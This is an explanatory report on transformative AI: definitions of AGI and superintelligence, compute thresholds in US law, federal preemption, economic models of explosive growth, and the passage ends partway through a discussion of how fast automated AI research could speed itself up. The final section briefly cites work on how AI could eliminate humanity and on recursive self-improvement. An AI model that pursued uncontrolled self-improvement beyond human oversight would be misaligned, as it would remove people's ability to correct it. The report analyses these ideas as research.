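# Whether advanced AI could transform civilisation, and how this shapes government responses

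## What do the main terms mean?

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that would change society about as much as farming or the Industrial Revolution did. Economists, AI researchers and politicians disagree about whether such AI is coming, and how soon. Some think machines that match or exceed human ability would remake the economy faster than steam and factories did. Others expect a slower, more ordinary technology that spreads as computers did. In the United States, this debate now overlaps with a constitutional one about whether the states or the federal government should regulate the most capable systems.

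"Artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" describe what a machine can do, while "transformative AI" describes its effect on the world. A system could meet one kind of definition without meeting the other, but people on every side of the debate use the three terms almost interchangeably.

### Definitions by capability

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) goes back to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. A few years later, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists as a term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. OpenAI's 2018 charter selects tasks by their economic value, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

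*Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), reviews nine such definitions and replaces the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, meaning how many kinds of task it does that well. The examples below come from the paper and are mostly from 2023.

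| Level | Performance required | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Image generators such as DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
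| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (superintelligence) |

The percentiles compare a system with people who have the skill in question, so its English prose is measured against that of adults who are fluent and literate in English. To earn a given level, a general system must also reach it on most cognitive tasks. A model that writes code like an expert but does most other work badly stays at level 1. The system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, but it doesn't have to perform physical tasks. "Competent AGI", at level 2, is closest to what most people mean by AGI, which is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. The September 2025 revision still lists it as "not yet achieved", but the paper's discussion of particular chatbots dates from two years earlier and is of little use for judging the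 models of late 2026.

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom requires a large margin over humans, while Morris and colleagues' level 5 requires no particular margin. A machine that was only slightly better than the best human at most tasks would therefore meet their definition but not his. This difference matters to anyone drafting a legal ban on superintelligence.

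The harder problem is measurement, because Morris and colleagues proposed no test. They left open which tasks a test should include and what share of them a system must pass, saying only that the share would be very high and probably below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the grid classes systems only as narrow or general. They proposed five grades of generality instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival AGI definitions, credits the scheme with making generality explicit but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more specification, and that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks. A Google-led follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), begins to develop a test by listing the cognitive abilities an AGI would have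 to match. For now, two competent people can disagree about whether the same model is AGI without either making a mistake.

### Definitions by effect

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how important AI might become and cared less about whether it resembled a human mind. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed version with three alternatives, any of which would suffice:

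- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, for roughly what people cost.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of the transition itself.

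The alternative about jobs is really a test of what AI can do. Karnofsky conceded that neither of his two definitions strictly implies the other, but he thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. That is a forecast about how societies respond to capable machines, and much of the economists' dispute is about it.

The bar for "transformative AI" is far higher than everyday usage suggests. For years, consultants and officials have called AI "transforming" because of changes to banking or office work. Open Philanthropy later published a note to distinguish its meaning from looser talk of a "4th industrial revolution". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that some definitions of AGI also rest on its effects. One such definition sets the threshold at $100 billion in profits.

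Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to clarify the term "transformative" by splitting it into three grades. All three require practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. The grades differ in breadth (how many parts of life change) and extremity (how large the change is).

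Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education. Nuclear weapons are the historical parallel. Nobody can unlearn how to build them, and they permanently changed how great powers weigh the risks of war, but they left farming, medicine and most work much as they were.

Transformative AI, the middle grade, would change most important aspects of life and would probably raise productivity across the economy. Electricity clearly meets this definition. It changed almost every part of daily life, and removing it now would very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale by disrupting healthcare and trade. It does not belong in the grade above because it did not, by itself, change the long-run trends in human welfare as the Industrial Revolution did.

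The top grade, radically transformative AI, is for changes extreme enough to shift the long-run curves of measures such as world output and war-making capacity, or to reverse trends that had looked permanent. The Industrial Revolution was a change of this kind. On a chart covering about four thousand years, both measures turn sharply upwards around it, even on a logarithmic scale, which makes the contrast between slow and fast periods look smaller.

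These grades don't sort technologies cleanly. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each grade by a technology's *potential* effects, but they seem to place nuclear weapons by the effects seen so far. A full nuclear war would change every measure of human welfare at once, so the weapons' potential arguably puts them in the top grade. The Industrial Revolution was a cluster of technologies tangled up with social change, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that no single invention has clearly produced a shift of that size. They reply that AI may be a cluster too, since one underlying method yields language systems, machine vision and robots.

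Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "*radically* transformative" for what Karnofsky calls "transformative". They use "transformative" alone for something about as big as electricity. From here on, this report uses "transformative" alone in Karnofsky's sense.

It is now easy to see how capability and effect can come apart. Suppose a laboratory builds a model that does accounting, legal drafting, diagnosis and most other desk work as well as the median professional. By the standard of Morris and colleagues, who count what a system could do and not where people use it, that model is AGI on the day it passes the tests. But licensing rules may still require a human doctor's signature, insurers may refuse to cover its mistakes, and clients may not want it. Society could look much the same several years later. (The same authors do think Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change", so they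 don't regard this as the likeliest outcome.)

Karnofsky describes the opposite case, a hypothetical system that can read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments to test them, but is useless at nearly everything else. It wouldn't be AGI, but it would still be transformative if it sped up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### How statutes identify advanced AI

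Legislators who want to regulate the most capable AI models need a definition that lets a company know whether the law covers it before it acts, and that a court can check. "AGI" does not meet this need because there is no agreed test of generality, and a definition based on AI's effects would apply only after those effects had occurred. Drafters have therefore relied on two measurable quantities, the computing used to train a model and the revenue of the company that trained it.

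The common threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication. The threshold refers to the total over the whole of training, not the number per second. By a standard rule of thumb, that total is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). By this estimate, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes almost exactly 10^26 operations. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 25,000 chips would need nearly four months to perform that many.

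A threshold based on training computing is attractive because a developer knows in advance how much it will use, since it has to budget for the chips. Within one generation of methods, more training computing has also tended to produce more capable models. A revenue threshold keeps the heaviest duties off universities and small start-ups, which could not easily pay for compliance. California's frontier AI law combines both tests for that reason.

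The number of operations used in training is a crude measure of danger. Better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. A small model trained on a large one's answers can gain much of its skill while staying below the threshold. Specialised systems can also fall below it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, took a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations to train. To close this gap, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold a thousand times lower for models that learn mainly from biological sequences. The 10^26 threshold is probably best treated as a way to decide which developers to examine, since it doesn't measure what a given model can do.

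### State and federal power over AI

The US Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers, including the power to regulate commerce among the states. The states have a general authority to govern, known as the police power, which includes protecting public health, safety and welfare. A state legislature can usually regulate AI within its borders under this power, without federal permission.

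The limit is the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". When a state law conflicts with a valid federal law, the federal law overrides it, which lawyers call preemption. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), describes the forms preemption takes. A hypothetical pair of rules shows how they differ.

A state might require the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to let an independent auditor test it before release, while a federal statute requires the same developer to run its own safety tests and send the results to a federal agency. A company could obey both, and if Congress went no further, the state rule would probably stand.

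Under **express preemption**, Congress adds a sentence barring states from imposing testing requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. This voids the audit rule, even though it was possible to obey both. The Supreme Court read the same words this way in 2012, when it held that federal law displaced California's extra rules for slaughterhouses. A state rule that only repeated the federal duty would usually survive, and the state could let injured people sue for breaches of it.

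**Field preemption** would apply if Congress created a federal licensing system for frontier models so complete that judges inferred it meant to leave the states no room to regulate, even though the statute didn't say so. This is the most sweeping form of preemption because it removes even state rules that agree with the federal ones. The Supreme Court has found that federal law occupies the fields of nuclear safety and the registration of foreigners. It doesn't infer field preemption from detailed regulation alone, and it defines the fields narrowly. In 1983 it let California block new nuclear plants until the state was satisfied about waste disposal, because the state's motive was economic rather than radiation safety.

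**Conflict preemption.** If the federal statute also barred developers, on security grounds, from showing an unreleased model to outsiders, a developer could not obey both this ban and the state's audit rule, so the ban would override the audit rule. The state could not defend its rule by arguing that the company could keep the model off the market, because the Court rejected that argument in a 2013 case about drug labels. A state law can also conflict with federal law by obstructing its purpose. If Congress deliberately left developers free to choose their own testing methods so that better ones would emerge, a state that required outside audits would obstruct that purpose. The Court reasoned this way in 2000, when it blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had wanted a mix of safety devices. In 2011 it allowed a similar claim about seatbelts, finding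 that manufacturers' freedom to choose was not an important federal aim in that case. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch would abandon this purpose-based test, though as of 2023 theirs was a minority view.

Those categories describe how federal law displaces state law, while "floor" and "ceiling" describe how much state law it displaces. If the invented federal statute sets a floor, its tests are a minimum, and the state may also require an outside audit. Congress usually signals a floor with a savings clause, a provision that protects certain state laws from preemption. If the statute sets a ceiling, developers must run the federal tests, and no state may require more. A company that operates nationally would generally prefer a ceiling, because it could plan for one set of tests, while a state that thinks the federal tests are weak would want a floor.

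Judges sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not intend to displace the states' historic police powers. Adkins and colleagues describe the Supreme Court's use of this presumption as inconsistent, and since 2016 most federal appeals courts to consider the question have stopped applying it when a statute expressly preempts state law. The exact wording of any AI bill therefore matters a lot, and some common wording is vague. Many proposals would preempt state AI laws but spare "generally applicable" ones. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* finds very little agreement among experts on what that term covers, beyond laws that do not single out AI. The invented audit rule would presumably be preempted and an ordinary negligence suit against the same developer would presumably survive, but many state laws fall between these two cases.

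Congress can also displace state rules without writing any of its own, as a bare moratorium on state AI laws would do. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) review of earlier technologies found that Congress does not typically preempt state laws without a federal replacement.

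## Could AI speed up economic growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did?

Economists can partly quantify Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, looked at growth in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. On his figures, this growth first passed 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, a tenfold increase over a period that includes the Industrial Revolution. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30% a year.

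Davidson, writing for Open Philanthropy, uses "explosive growth" to mean gross world product growing by more than 30% a year. The world economy now doubles every 20 to 30 years, and at 30% growth it would double every two or three years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same threshold, but output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster doesn't count.

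Economies have never grown this fast before. Income per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and even China, copying technology from elsewhere, averaged only 9.5% between 1979 and 2018. In the survey of long-run growth forecasts that Davidson found most useful, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. But the survey had no questions about advanced AI, and the experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

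### The feedback loop

The case for explosive growth makes four claims. AI can do the work people do. Companies can copy AI workers and build more of them, as they already do with machines. More research labour yields more ideas. The extra output then pays for more AI workers and more research.

Economists usually start from a production function, an equation that turns inputs into output. A common one is:

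Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is annual output. K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers, and L is labour. A is the stock of useful ideas, which economists measure as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour don't explain. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and is roughly 0.3 in rich economies.

Suppose a country doubles both its capital (K) and its labour (L). It can build a copy of every factory and staff each copy with the same number of workers as the original, so output doubles. It doesn't need a second set of ideas, because two factories can use the same solar panel design at once. If the ideas improve as well, output more than doubles.

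New ideas come from research, which needs an equation of its own. In slightly simplified notation, Erdil and Besiroglu's version is:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ ÷ A^φ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and R is research effort. λ measures how much extra effort helps, given that researchers duplicate one another's work. φ measures how much harder the next improvement gets as the stock of ideas grows. Erdil and Besiroglu use US data to put λ/φ at about 0.32. At that value, a permanent doubling of research effort eventually raises A by about 25%.

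Together the equations explain why growth doesn't accelerate today. A country can reinvest output in capital and research, but it can't reinvest output to produce more workers, and since about 1880 people in rich countries have had fewer children as they became richer. If a country doubles its capital and research while its workforce stays the same, output rises by only about 54% (2^0.3 × 1.25). Each round of reinvestment is therefore weaker than the last, and growth can be sustained only if the population keeps growing.

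If AI can do every job, labour becomes something a company can buy. The country can then double L along with everything else, and output rises by a factor of about 2.5 (2 × 1.25). Each round of reinvestment is proportionally larger than the one before, so the growth rate rises.

Davidson thinks this kind of feedback loop has existed before. For most of history, more ideas meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas. In his account, the loop broke when rising incomes stopped producing more children, and AI workers would restore it. He cites Michael Kremer's work on five regions that were cut off from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as the theory implies. But five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate. David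 Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a model of this kind to the long historical record and found that growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model could easily explain. This is evidence against a smooth loop, since it looks more like a one-off jump.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models extreme cases of automation. If machines produce all goods while technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises forever but is finite on any given date. If machines also do all the research, output can become infinite on a particular date. Davidson responds that growth models only apply within bounds, and that this one would stop applying long before output became infinite.

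The ideas loop would also take a long time to produce explosive growth. On Erdil and Besiroglu's numbers, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about a quarter. Starting from 3% a year, growth would take more than 90 years to reach 30% through this loop alone. Explosive growth within a few decades therefore depends heavily on how cheaply companies can build AI workers.

### What an AI worker costs

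Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the cost of an AI worker from the computing power of the human brain. Their best guess was that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and computing on that scale cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. At that cost, if society saved and invested a fifth of its income, a typical share for a Western country, the stock of AI workers and machines would grow fast enough to push economic growth above 30% a year, even without new ideas.

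The result is sensitive to the assumed computing power of the brain. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is within the range of expert estimates, the cost rises to $150,000 and society would have to invest its entire income. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would take roughly eight years to offset a tenfold error. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies and any rise in chip prices as demand grows. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves estimated that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force.

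Energy and land could also run short. By their figures, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar power as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover only one or two percent of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before reaching either limit, even with no gain in efficiency. At 30% a year, that would take about 18 years. So these limits probably don't prevent explosive growth, but they might keep it short.

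Another worry is that more workers don't automatically make anyone richer. If the human population doubled, world output might double too, leaving income per person unchanged. AI workers don't consume, so the same number of humans would have to consume what they produce, in the form of better or more plentiful goods. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth much harder if AI can't speed up research. They add that most people could consume far more without any new invention, since raising everyone to the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times over.

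### Bottlenecks

Most economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth think it won't do every task, and that the remaining tasks will limit how fast the economy grows. For example, an architects' office might spend 80% of its staff time on drawings and calculations and 20% on site visits. If software made the drawings and calculations instant, each building would still need the same site visits. Even with all its staff visiting sites, the office could finish at most five times as many buildings.

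An economy like this could grow at most fivefold. Spread over 20 years, that is about 8.4% a year, which would be very fast for a rich country but far below 30%. Growth would pass 30% a year only if the whole change happened within about six years.

The limit of five assumes that nothing can replace a site visit, but clients might accept fewer visits if drawings became free and very good. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution (σ). When σ is zero, tasks must be done in fixed proportions. When σ is one or more, no single task is essential, and infinite progress on some tasks produces infinite output. The gain also depends on whether the freed workers can move to the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that they can. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a formula in which no workers move. The table applies both formulas to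 the 80/20 case.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output if workers stay put | Output if freed workers move | Yearly growth over 20 years if they move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | No change | 5 times | 8.4% |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 10 times | 12.2% |
| 0.5 | 5 times | 25 times | 17.5% |

None of these cases reaches 30% annual growth over 20 years, though the 25-fold rise would if it took 12. All of them also assume that automated work is free and unlimited. If AI supplied only nine times as much labour as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even if every task were automated.

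The two pairs of economists disagree about σ. Erdil and Besiroglu think bottlenecks would block a massive rise only if σ were below about a third. They consider such low values implausible because studies of how easily capital replaces labour put it between 0.45 and 0.87. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The published estimates can't settle the disagreement because they measure substitution between capital and labour in general, rather than between individual tasks. The two differ because firms can also change which tasks they automate, and substitution between tasks is much harder to observe.

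With σ at 0.3, even extreme automation raises output only slightly at first. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 2%. If half of all paid labour, roughly the part done at a computer, became infinitely productive, they calculate that GDP would rise by about 18%. Both figures assume that workers stay in their current jobs, which is a strong assumption when half the labour force would be free to do other work.

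Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth. In their cautious scenario, AI continues the automation of the past 70 years, growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In the fast scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income approaches infinity before 2060 unless some essential task always requires people.

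These simulations rest on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". For each industry, they asked ChatGPT which of about a hundred or more tasks machines had taken over, and when. From the answers, they estimate that machines in US private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs. When they halve the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported, this gap shrinks to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers in this preliminary draft may change, so I would put more weight on its logic than on its dates.

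Both pairs of economists nevertheless agree that when σ is below one, the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, because automating each one removes a constraint on everything else. Growth therefore stays modest while AI takes over most work, then surges if it takes over the rest. If people must always do 5% of the tasks, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of about 3.6 times, after which growth falls to the rate at which people's own productivity improves.

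The remaining dispute is about timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to the paper, the blogger Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Charles Jones's case that AI's contribution to growth will be modest in the medium term, but also quotes him as saying that AI will likely be the "most transformative technology of the modern era".

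### Decades of science in a few years

Faster research might remove the bottlenecks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the idea to technology as a whole and ask readers to imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 taking place in a decade.

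The idea equation gives an estimate of how much research effort this would take. Suppose technology normally improves by 1% a year and researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1). To fit a century of progress into ten years, research effort must start at ten times today's level and keep rising, because each discovery makes the next one harder, until it reaches about 230 times today's level at the end of the decade. Human researchers could not supply that much effort, but companies can copy AI researchers, so reaching it with AI would depend mostly on computing power, provided that a shortage of thinking is what limits research.

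Aghion and colleagues doubt that AI could speed up growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ideas may get harder to find because the easy ones have gone, in which case AI would improve researchers' ability to find ideas without adding to the ideas left to find. Some limits are physical. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have made only modest gains because the laws of thermodynamics cap their efficiency, and economic growth hasn't accelerated. Davidson replies that his models already include the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and that the number of AI systems doing research could grow fast enough to more than offset it.

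Experiments are harder to speed up. If a new drug takes three years of laboratory work and seven years of trials, instant laboratory work makes the whole process only about 1.4 times faster. Amodei, who discusses this limit at length, argues that trials are often slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any effect, and that better drugs would need shorter trials. That is plausible for some diseases, but it helps much less with a treatment meant to prevent dementia over 20 years, because researchers would still have to wait to learn whether it worked. A speed-up as large as the one Amodei describes seems more likely in fields where simulation can replace experiments than in medicine as a whole.

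### Acemoglu's small number

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, skips the long run and asks what AI will add over ten years. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses a rule known as Hulten's theorem. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in productivity is roughly the share of the economy those tasks represent multiplied by the average saving on them. His inputs were as follows:

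- About 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, are ones that AI could affect.
- Companies will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI saves about 27% of labour costs on these tasks. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, his upper estimate for the rise in TFP over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP would rise somewhat more because companies would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the GDP rise as 1.1% to 1.6% over the ten years.

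All three inputs may be wrong for newer systems. The 20% came from judgements about what language models of 2023 could do. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, for which a company often had to pay for a custom system. One general model can now serve thousands of uses. The 27% is an average from early experiments in which people used a chatbot to help with writing or customer service. An agent that completes a long task unaided could save far more, but only if nobody has to check the result closely.

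Suppose AI affects 40% of tasks, companies profitably use it for half of those, and it saves half the labour cost. The same multiplication then gives a gain of about 5.3%, or half a percentage point a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024 and estimated about 0.7 points a year. Either gain would be very good for public finances but far short of explosive growth.

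The larger disagreement is about what Acemoglu's multiplication leaves out. It counts savings on existing tasks, but not discoveries made by AI or AI workers that companies pay for out of the growth those workers produce. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* challenges how he divides up the ways AI could raise productivity. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so it can't be used to test a claim about very large ones. Acemoglu's estimate is best read as a forecast for a decade in which AI remains a tool.

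### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect organisations to take well over a decade to learn to use advanced AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish this slow process from inventing a method and from building useful products. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came about 40 years later, once owners had redesigned the whole factory floor around small motors and retrained their workers.

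Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they still expect AI to have large effects, but over decades. They think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, such as in hospitals. The growth rate depends heavily on this timing. A 10,000-fold rise in output would count as explosive if it took 30 years, but over 80 years it comes to about 12% a year.

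There are two good reasons to think the obstacles to adopting AI could be overcome. First, a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and rebuild, but a company with an internet connection can use a new model on the day of its release, and a start-up has no old routines to unlearn. Second, the rewards for moving first would be enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s, but smugglers defeated the policy so thoroughly that Parliament had repealed it by the 1840s. Davidson adds that only one country would need to remove the obstacles for growth to accelerate.

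But in the English case, the technology took about 60 years to spread, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable than to explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that long delays are possible, but they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson's 2021 estimate was "more than 10%", based on a better than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a better than one in three chance that it then leads to explosive growth.

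### What the economy shows so far

AI is spreading faster than electricity did, at least by the simplest measure, the share of firms that use it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) draws on the Census Bureau's regular survey of American firms, in which the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would be using it in about five years. However, the survey counts a firm that occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot the same as one that has reorganised its work around AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such reorganisation to be slow.

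The best evidence on bottlenecks comes from programming, where AI is strongest. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads showed no matching increase. This is what we would expect from Jones and Tonetti's argument. Writing code took much less effort, but somebody still had to decide what to build and check that it worked, and users had no more time to try new programs. Believers in explosive growth can answer that AI will take over the checking next. A narrowing gap between coding activity and releases would be a sign of that.

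Evidence from employment is mixed on whether AI replaces workers or merely helps them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. A loss concentrated among beginners fits the claim that AI can substitute for labour, since beginners do the routine work that companies can most easily hand over to it. However, the loss is far smaller than the general replacement that the growth equations require, and a weak market for new graduates could account for part of the loss.

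National productivity figures are the least helpful evidence for now. US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT, but the rate often changes by more than a point from one year to the next. Those swings would hide Acemoglu's predicted gain of less than 0.07 points a year, and even a gain several times larger. Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario is easier to check because it requires growth above 6% by 2030. Davidson wrote in 2021 that the lack of early signs in economic statistics was a reason to doubt that a growth explosion would come within the next couple of decades, so ordinary growth in 2026 would fit his expectations too.

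## Could AI research speed itself up, and how soon?

The fastest growth scenarios need a huge supply of cheap AI workers, and AI research is one of the first jobs those workers could take over. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

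In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that AI progress could slow down even if AI did all the research. This would happen if each discovery made the next one harder to find and the better AI didn't add enough research effort to compensate.

Good's argument also doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole company of researchers, AI agents, automated tests and computers, so long as each round of improvements makes the next easier to produce. Nor does the AI need to be good at everything, since a system that was excellent at AI research but hopeless at medicine could still keep the loop going.

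Twenty-two researchers restated the argument in September 2026. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and two senior figures at AI companies, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind a model. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, but it usually has to wait years for a factory that can make a better chip.

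Chan and colleagues also estimate how many AI systems one company could run as researchers. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. Models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so those computers could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, but even two million is far more than the few thousand researchers that a leading company employs. However, the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and OpenAI would have to take the chips away from its paying customers.

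### How fast would the loop run?

The equation for ideas in the previous section also works for AI software:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is software efficiency, so doubling it lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. E is research effort, λ again measures the benefit of extra effort, and β replaces φ in measuring how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β, which researchers call r, determines whether the loop speeds up. A permanent doubling of research effort eventually multiplies A by 2^r.

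Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles too. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for twelve doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
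| 0.8 | 6 months | 6.9 months | 7.9 months | About 14 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 years |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | About 3 years |

Twelve doublings would make the software about 4,000 times more efficient. At r = 0.8, the number of AI researchers keeps growing, but the difficulty of the problems grows faster, so progress gradually slows.

At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number would fit into about 46 months. This can't happen in reality, because any useful computation needs some minimum number of operations, so r must fall below 1 at some point. Nobody knows how many doublings would happen before then.

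Estimates of r for AI are much higher than Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.32 for the US economy. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is very large. One 90% range runs from 0.38 to 2.71, and only one of the three lies entirely above 1.

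Chan and colleagues average these estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster than today. This result assumes complete automation from the start and no other bottleneck.

There is good reason to suspect these values of r are too high. The number of AI researchers and the amount of computing power grew together, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

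### What could slow it down?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. According to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training runs of its products, and most of the rest for experiments. If millions of AI researchers shared a fixed stock of chips, each would have very little computing power for experiments.

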